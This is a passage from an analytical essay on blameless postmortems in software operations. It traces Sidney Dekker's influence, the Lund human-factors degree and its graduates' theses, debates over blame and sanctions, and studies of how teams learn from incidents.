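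Dekker then turned to work that goes well. At one hospital, care left about one patient in 13 worse off, and investigators of those cases found miscalculations, poor communication and ignored guidelines. Dekker and his colleagues studied the other 12 in 13 and found the same problems. He said that when care went well, people were more willing to stop under pressure, listen to dissent, and not treat past success as a guarantee. He gave no measurements for this comparison. If it is right, it is a problem for postmortems, because a team that studies only failures cannot tell which of the conditions it finds are also present when work goes well.

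Dekker therefore urged the engineers in his 2017 audience to look well beyond the postmortem and study how people get work done despite the obstacles. His example was an airport on a Greek island, where pilots fly in just above passing traffic and touch down before the permitted point so that they can take an earlier runway exit and save five to seven minutes. They don't report this as an incident, because they consider it normal work. He credited Woods's research group and Hollnagel with much of this thinking.

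### The Lund master's programme

Some engineers also took a degree, the MSc in Human Factors and System Safety at Lund, which Dekker founded and which began in 2006. Lund University's *MSc in Human Factors and Systems Safety* describes a two-year, part-time programme for working professionals, who study mostly at a distance. They begin with a week in Lund, return for further "learning laboratories", and write a thesis in the second year, normally about a problem from their own work. Students who started in January 2022 paid 170,000 Swedish kronor plus tax.

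Lund University's *Curriculum* lists the current courses, which add up to 60 credits, or one year of full-time study:

- The new view of human factors and system safety (10 credits)
- The sociology of safety and accidents (10)
- Accountability and learning from failure (10)
- Methods in safety science (15)
- A thesis or project (15)

The first two courses present theories in which safety depends more on systems than on individuals, and the third covers what this means for accountability. Graduates should be able to avoid judgemental language about past actions. The degree thus starts from Dekker's position, although the university also expects students to know the limits of every model they use.

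More than 80 alumni came to the programme's 20-year jubilee on 11 and 12 June 2026, where Dekker and Hollnagel gave keynote talks, according to Lund University's *Alumni*. In the conference volume, *20-Year Jubilee of the MSc Programme in Human Factors and System Safety*, Woltjer and Bergström (2026) credit students from IT operations, health care and child services with changing their idea of a high-risk industry. The two used to define one by the energy it could release, and now look at what its behaviour can do to life, health and wellbeing. The talk titles on the jubilee programme cover aviation, policing, diving, oil and medical laboratories, among other subjects, but none mentions software.

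### Four theses on software

Allspaw (2015), in *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, examined how engineers diagnosed a real outage. It happened at Etsy on 4 December 2014, in the busy season before Christmas. The personalised part of the homepage failed while the team that ran it was starting a lunchtime session about that very feature, as the blog summary *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020) recounts. Allspaw reconstructed what the engineers did, with a separate timeline for each, and identified four rules of thumb:

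1. Look first for a link with a recent change to the software.
2. If there is none, widen the search to anything that might have contributed.
3. Choose the direction that comes to mind most easily, because the symptoms match either a recent incident or an old one that was hard to diagnose.
4. When changing the software to fix the problem, rely on review by colleagues more than on automated tests.

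These rules come from a single outage at a company where Allspaw was a senior executive, so other teams may work differently. The thesis describes the rules without testing whether they are good.

An earlier Etsy outage shows how the first rule can fail. In *Learning Effectively From Incidents*, Allspaw (2021) described how a newly hired engineer removed a style file for old web browsers in September 2012, after several colleagues had reviewed and tested the change. Etsy's "page not found" message still referred to the deleted file, so each request for a missing page produced an error message, which requested the deleted file and produced another error message. Hundreds of servers stopped responding, and staff had to cut the power to restart them. The engineers had at first dismissed the change as irrelevant because the site ran normally for about five minutes after its release. The incident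 led to the three-armed sweater award.

Reed's is the only one of the four theses about postmortems themselves. Reed (2018), in *Maps, Context, and Tribal Knowledge*, surveyed the industry and sorted companies' postmortem templates into three types, which he called the Record-Keeper, the Facilitator and the Sign-Post. He then studied three teams at a well-known internet company. They used their postmortem documents to map a system that kept changing, to share background knowledge within and between teams, and to pass on the company's culture. Sharing this knowledge replaced fixed lists of repairs, so their approach was closer to Etsy's guide than to Google's workbook. Reed calls the findings "existence proofs". They show that a capable company can learn in these ways, but not how many companies do or whether those companies have fewer incidents as a result.

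The two later theses deal with everyday decisions. DeVita (2024), in *To Deploy, or Not to Deploy, That is the Question*, interviewed 15 people about releasing changes to running services. Their decisions depended on how uncertain and risky a change seemed, on timing, and on their relationships with colleagues. Studying these decisions is close to what Dekker had recommended in 2017, because most releases succeed and never lead to a postmortem.

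In *Adaptive Tactics in Software Operations*, Wettick (2024) studied how engineers ask for help during incidents. He collected chat transcripts, monitoring data and code records from four cases, and used them to prompt people's memories in interviews. Engineers wanted help with diagnosis and repair, but also with coordination, cross-checking, information and approval. Some posted a "scary" graph to convey urgency. All four recoveries required extra people, which is unsurprising in a study of requests for help. The more useful finding is how much the engineers who asked for help relied on experience and existing relationships to know whom to ask. A company could easily lose that knowledge through staff turnover without noticing.

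### What the graduates did next

Allspaw left Etsy and founded a consultancy, Adaptive Capacity Labs, with Woods and Cook, who died in August 2022. Allspaw told the podcast Last Week in AWS that he had convinced some of his heroes to join him. The firm credits Woods with founding resilience engineering, the study of how organisations adapt to surprise, after several NASA accidents. It studies clients' incidents with methods from accident investigation and cognitive research, and trains staff to do more than fill in a template.

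After two years of this work, Allspaw reported in *Findings From The Field* that the industry was poor at learning from incidents. Managers and engineers disagreed about what learning meant, and companies gave it low priority and focused narrowly on fixing things. His firm sells training and so has an interest in this diagnosis, but Google's and Atlassian's own guides give repairs the same prominence. In his 2021 talk, Allspaw proposed judging progress by whether more people read the reports, link to them and come to the meetings voluntarily. At one company, 80 engineers had come to a single review. These signs are easy to observe, but they measure interest more directly than learning.

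Other graduates shared what they had studied with working engineers. Reed presented Allspaw's thesis and Dekker's *Field Guide* at QCon, a software conference, in 2018. DeVita (2021) previewed her thesis research in *To Deploy or Not to Deploy*, a post on a blog for system administrators, more than two years before Lund published the thesis.

### How much of this came from Dekker

Dekker's largest contribution was his argument against blame and the vocabulary that goes with it. PagerDuty and Code for America took these from his books, and Allspaw put them into a form that engineers could use at work. Many companies then learned from Allspaw, Etsy or Google without needing to read Dekker. Companies that don't cite Dekker may still have been influenced by him. For example, Salesforce's advice to ask "how" matches Allspaw's, and Allspaw had trained Etsy's facilitators with Dekker's *Field Guide*.

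Cook and Woods were more closely involved with the software industry. *Web Operations* included Cook's essay *How Complex Systems Fail* two years before Allspaw's post. Both men later worked in the SNAFUcatchers consortium, which placed researchers from Ohio State University in companies such as IBM, Salesforce and Etsy. In *On adaptive capacity in incident response*, Cook and Allspaw give the consortium much of the credit for the growing number of companies that have taken up resilience engineering since 2013, although both were core members of it. Allspaw described its research at the 2017 summit where Dekker also spoke, according to a transcript from the organiser, IT Revolution. Adaptive Capacity Labs' *Company Profile* traces the firm's intellectual lineage to Cook.

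Dekker also shares credit for the Lund degree. Gene Kim, introducing Allspaw's 2021 talk, named Cook, Dekker and Woods as Allspaw's advisers there. The keywords of the four theses include "cognitive systems engineering", "anomaly response" and "adaptive capacity", which are terms from Woods's side of the field, but not "human error" or "just culture". Keywords are weak evidence, but these fit the subjects the graduates chose. Dekker's books gave engineers a reason to stop blaming one another, and those who went on to study how colleagues handle incidents mostly used the methods of Woods and Cook.

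## Criticism of "blameless" culture, and the evidence

Much of the criticism of blameless postmortems comes from people who run them. They share Dekker's aims but think no postmortem can be truly blameless, or that companies use the term for something else. Some also think a company needs some blame. These disputes depend partly on whether blameless reviews make software more reliable, which researchers have hardly studied.

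### Blame-aware reviews

J. Paul Reed wrote in TechBeacon, around 2016, that there is no such thing as a blameless postmortem. He compared trying to hold one to a family holiday dinner, where everyone suppresses their opinions until somebody can't. He cited Brené Brown's description of blame, from a 2010 talk, as "a way to discharge pain and discomfort", and concluded that evolution and upbringing have ingrained the habit too deeply for people to stop. People also blame themselves, as when an engineer confesses to mistyping a command. Whether people blame themselves or others, the group stops looking for an explanation.

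In the blame-aware postmortem that Reed prefers, the group admits that people will blame, lets them express it productively, and keeps moving the discussion past it. He advises teams to meet within 48 hours of an incident and use the same format every time, so they can give more attention to how people react. Managers also have to behave this way outside the meeting. At one company Reed worked with, reviews stayed hostile despite efforts to improve them. It turned out that a senior vice-president was holding weekly meetings where staff had to explain outages and "take responsibility", which set them against one another.

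Reed supports his claim about evolution with a talk about shame, which is weak support. He also says research shows benefits for safety, burnout and business results, but does not name any studies. His advice depends only on the weaker premise that people keep blaming after someone tells them not to, which Etsy's facilitators had seen themselves.

The main advice in Gallego's 2016 lesson on blame awareness at Etsy was to point out bias without shaming anyone. It came from Morgan Evans, a co-author of Etsy's guide. In the slides by Lauter and colleagues, Gallego illustrated outcome bias with a misspelled page header, a fault that stops users logging in, and a site that runs 15 per cent faster. An engineer could have worked with equal care in all three cases, but colleagues would judge the work very differently. Gallego also told facilitators to look for the question behind a biased remark.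 For example, "They should have tested it" might become a question about how the team decides what to test.

Google recommends something similar while keeping the word "blameless". In one of its invented dialogues, a vice-president says somebody must have known an idea was bad, and asks why nobody listened. An engineer asks in reply whether there were warning signs and why "we might have dismissed them". The engineer has turned blame into a question, as Gallego advises. The blameless and blame-aware approaches therefore differ little in a well-run meeting, but a blame-aware team is less likely to treat an outburst of blame as a failure of the method.

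### Blame and sanction

In March 2017, about 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University met in New York for a workshop named Stella, where they compared incidents. The SNAFUcatchers consortium wrote in its report on the workshop that companies often confuse blame with sanction. Blame attributes a bad outcome to a source, as when people say rain ruined a picnic. A sanction is a penalty imposed on a person, such as a parking fine. Many reviews that companies call blameless are really sanctionless, and even sanctions are hard to give up entirely.

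By this definition, almost no useful postmortems are blameless. When Etsy's facilitator helped Phil's colleagues discover the misleading font, the group moved the blame from Phil to a web page. Allspaw promised engineers in 2012 that the company would not punish them, so "sanctionless" would have been a more accurate name for the practice.

The difference matters more when a company promises blamelessness but can still impose sanctions. The consortium called accountability "nice-speak for blaming and sanctioning", because the word lets a company look benevolent while it keeps the power to punish. Dekker means something else by forward-looking accountability, but an engineer who hears the word from a manager can't be sure which meaning the manager intends.

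The consortium also found that companies take a "no blame" position much more easily when an incident costs little than when it is expensive. Senior managers often take over the serious cases. Reviews of incidents that cost a lot of money or involve a regulator can become "staged events", where people make carefully vetted statements and avoid certain topics. Technical staff usually notice, and they learn that the company's priority is to save face. Blaming an individual is also useful to a company because it makes managers look diligent, clears everyone else, and relieves the anxiety that follows a disaster.

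If this is typical, companies abandon blameless reviews just when they have the most to learn. The workshop is limited evidence for that, because each of the three companies presented an incident that staff had contained before it became a full outage. The remarks about severe incidents come from the participants' wider experience and from earlier research.

Even in ordinary reviews, these companies concentrated on code and architecture and rarely examined staffing, management or the pressure to release software quickly. A company can therefore avoid blaming its engineers and still end up with a first story, in which a software fault replaces human error as the cause and nobody examines managers' decisions.

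### The case for some blame

The engineer Rein Henrichs argued in a 2019 talk that people need blame, whereas Reed treats it as a habit to work around. *Beyond Blameless*, a summary of the talk that Henrichs wrote as Senior Oops Engineer, draws on research in moral psychology. On this account, people use blame to enforce shared norms, and no society could function without it. Blame begins as a feeling, like anger, but people can also reason about it. Others may ask the blamer for a "warrant", or sufficient justification, and reject a weak one. Sanctions range from a remark that something was wrong to vilification, and people usually fit them to the behaviour. According to Henrichs, excessive punishment is relatively rare and itself breaks a strong norm.

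Henrichs also argues that when teams don't understand blame, they try to avoid it by not discussing who did what, and so lose the chance to learn from the people who know most. This criticism applies to PagerDuty's advice to refer to an unspecified responder.

The argument is weakest in its claim that excessive punishment is rare. That may be true among equals, but an engineer cannot easily demand a justification from an executive who controls their job. Time and careful reasoning don't guarantee a useful judgement either. The judges in the Kalmar case had both, and their verdict did nothing about the ampoules. Henrichs accepts that a bad outcome, or dislike of the person, can distort blame, and that people may feel entitled to their hostility. Henrichs therefore also recommends blame awareness, and suggests that facilitators begin with a statement such as the Agile Prime Directive, which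 says that everyone "did the best job they could" with the knowledge and resources they had.

Blameless reviews assume that everyone involved had good intentions, which is sometimes false. In 2024 an engineer discovered that a trusted contributor to XZ Utils, a compression tool used on many Linux systems, had hidden a backdoor in it. A review that assumed good intentions would have missed the most important fact, that the contributor did this deliberately. Defenders of blameless reviews reply that the method was never meant for attackers. But a team may not know at the start that it is dealing with an attacker, and a method that assumes good faith is poorly suited to finding out.

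Incompetence is a harder case for blameless culture, because the person may be honest and willing to talk. According to a Japanese hospital, a neurosurgeon who joined its staff in 2019 was involved in a series of surgical accidents over about six months. Two patients died and six were left with disabilities. An investigator following Dekker would ask how the hospital supervised the surgeon and why colleagues couldn't prevent the next operation. These are good questions, but to protect patients, the hospital also needed to stop the surgeon from operating while it answered them.

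One solution is to use the postmortem to explain the incident and a separate process, with its own evidence, to decide what to do about the person. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, has a model policy of this kind that would stop criminal courts from using evidence collected by accident investigators but still let prosecutors gather their own. A software company could likewise keep postmortem statements out of performance reviews and judge competence from everyday work. The company would also need a rule for when to call in security staff.

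### Fewer sanctions or none

The main argument for blameless reviews is that punishment suppresses information. The SNAFUcatchers argue that the knowledge gained from an open examination is worth more than the benefit of castigating individuals, but which is worth more can vary from case to case.

The case for leniency is clearly strong for an honest mistake, which a threat can hardly prevent. It is weaker for a deliberate act, because a threat may deter it and a person who meant harm is unlikely to give a candid account whatever the company promises. Some sanctions could even help a company learn more. If engineers can admit mistakes safely, a penalty for deleting logs or lying in the review gives them another reason to be open.

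The cases in between are the hardest. The captain of a Royal Air Maroc Express flight switched off a ground-proximity warning so it would not distract him while he deliberately broke the rules, and later tried to hide what he had done. Fear of dismissal gave him a reason to lie. An honest account might have revealed how the airline had come to tolerate such flying, and that tolerance would continue after he was dismissed. But if the airline had promised never to dismiss anyone, it might have learned the truth and still been unable to keep him out of the cockpit.

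When engineers can't tell which acts managers will later call reckless, they may keep quiet about innocent ones too, so even a rarely used penalty can silence many people. Dekker's question of who draws the line is therefore a practical one. The argument that punishment suppresses information supports protecting what engineers say in a review and having few sanctions, limited to conduct they can recognise in advance, but it doesn't support abolishing sanctions.

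### Doubts within safety science

People in Dekker's own field also have doubts. In the 2026 Lund jubilee volume edited by Woltjer and Bergström, the safety specialist Carsten Busch asks whether the new view has an "evolutionary disadvantage". He treats safety ideas as memes, which spread by copying and change along the way. His example of a successful one is the accident triangle, which relates serious injuries to a much larger number of minor accidents and near misses. Herbert Heinrich published the idea in 1929, and others have adapted it since. New-view ideas have to compete with simpler ones. Complexity competes with linear cause and effect, and restorative justice competes with retributive justice. Busch notes that a significant number of Lund's students change jobs to work in line with what they have learned.

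Busch also worries that an idea that spreads can turn into a formula or ritual that misses the point. He cites Gerald Weinberg's "law of raspberry jam": "The wider you spread it, the thinner it gets." This worry fits software better than his first. "Blameless postmortem" is a catchy phrase that spread quickly, and Atlassian now combines it with a search for root causes. However, Busch offers an analogy and does not measure how either kind of idea spreads.

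In the same volume, Bram Couteaux and Anthony Smoker review the evidence for Safety-II, Hollnagel's proposal to study how things usually go right. They counted 100 journal articles in 2025 with the term in the title or abstract. They also searched for papers with empirical findings and found seven, five of them from conferences. The best result came from Couteaux's own work at an airline. He studied how pilots achieved stable landing approaches in a sample of 5,000 flights, and the airline changed its procedures and training. Unstable approaches fell by 37 per cent in a year. The review describes no comparison group, so something else may have contributed. This is still better evidence than Dekker gave in 2017 when he urged software engineers to study successful work.

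### Studies of learning from software incidents

Sillito and Pope (2024), in *Learning From Lessons Learned*, analysed 13 public incident reports from companies including GitHub, Cloudflare and Slack, and interviewed seven practitioners. The reports listed 50 lessons, of which 29 had at least one planned action. In these preliminary findings, organisations sometimes recorded lessons without learning them. One interviewee had seen repairs cause new incidents. Another thought that only about one report every two or three weeks was worth reading. The paper also describes a team, tired of outages caused by configuration changes, that met over lunch in 2018 and designed a tool to prevent them, but nobody had started building it five years later.

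Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025), in *Learning From Software Failures*, interviewed ten engineers at a national space research centre and five people elsewhere. The centre's engineers relied on memory, casual conversation and one very experienced colleague, although the researchers had expected an organisation that writes flight software to have careful procedures for learning. All ten had seen the same kinds of problem return. The experienced colleague recalled a project manager who rang in tears because a satellite would not start, although someone had fixed the fault three months earlier.

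The engineers blamed a lack of time, staff turnover and scattered documents for this. Fear of punishment is not among the main obstacles in the paper, which suggests that removing that fear would not be enough. But the sample questions don't ask about it, and two of the ten interviewees were co-authors who had supervised the interviewer's internship at the centre. Interviewees might therefore not have volunteered such a complaint.

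The largest study concerns Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. Pope and Sillito (2026) collected 477 incident reports from 2015 to 2024, with 1,362 proposed actions. They followed these into 810 tasks and 1,703 code reviews, and compared them with a random sample of other work:

| | Work after incidents | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.6% | 61.6% |
| Median time to close a task | 68 days | 29 days |
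| Median time to close a code review | 16 hours | 16 minutes |
| Code changes in the main server configuration repository | 53.6% | 11.6% |

The completion rate was higher mostly because fewer of these tasks were duplicates or invalid. About 30 per cent of the proposed actions had no link to a task or code review, so the researchers could not follow them. Teams gave incident work higher priority, but priority had no clear relation to how long a task stayed open. Some tasks needed more investigation, and teams forgot others. Google argues that teams forget repairs nobody tracks, but teams at Wikimedia also forgot some they were tracking. The researchers followed changes only until they entered the code repository, so they can't say whether the changes prevented incidents.

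None of the three studies compares blameless reviews with punitive ones. They show that teams can lose a lesson after the meeting, even if people spoke openly in it. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues add that there is no established way to measure the value of such reviews.

Automation appeals to teams that are short of time, and some now use AI to draft the timeline. *My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool* (Salter, 2026) describes a 2026 industry event where someone told Allspaw that AI saved a lot of time by sifting data, building timelines and reducing the need for interviews. Allspaw asked which data the AI left out as unimportant and how it selected events. He pointed out that every timeline reflects its author's judgement, so the same questions apply to people. Losing the interviews may be a bigger problem, because logs rarely record what engineers expected or assumed. Allspaw also doubted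 the time savings, citing a 2025 study by the research group METR in which developers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools in that study are now out of date, so it is a reason to measure the savings rather than to assume there are none.

### Google's claim and the airline statistic

Google makes the most direct claim for the practice, that "a truly blameless postmortem culture results in more reliable systems". It bases this on "our experience", and its main example is the disk-erasing incident, where it credits the repairs with limiting a later incident. This is evidence for the value of good repairs, which a company that punished the engineer might also have made, although Google would argue that frightened staff would have revealed less about what needed repairing. Google also prints a blaming postmortem for contrast, but it is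 a teaching example and does not show what a punitive company would have done. Google has thousands of postmortems and could examine whether more open ones led to fewer repeat incidents, but the chapter contains no such analysis.

Dekker's best-known statistic comes from aviation. In his 2017 talk, he said that, according to figures from MIT, airlines that report more incidents have lower passenger mortality. He said he and his colleagues had found the same pattern in construction, retail and other fields, and he advised his audience to fly home with whichever airline had the most incidents. He did not name the MIT study or give the size of the effect.

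The pattern is plausible but has several possible explanations. An airline with more money may have both a better reporting system and better maintenance and training. Fatal crashes are also so rare that one accident can change an airline's ranking. Even if reporting prevents deaths, the statistic does not show that a lack of punishment produces the reports. The fall in reports after the Dutch prosecutions supports that claim, but it is a single case from air traffic control.

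In the same talk, Dekker said that counting small errors does not help to predict disasters, yet here more reported incidents apparently predict fewer deaths. The two claims are compatible if the number of reports mainly measures how willing people are to speak. This would make it difficult for software companies to test blameless reviews. If the reviews work as intended, engineers will report more incidents at first, even if the software is no less reliable. A company would need a measure that does not depend on people's reports, such as automatically recorded downtime.
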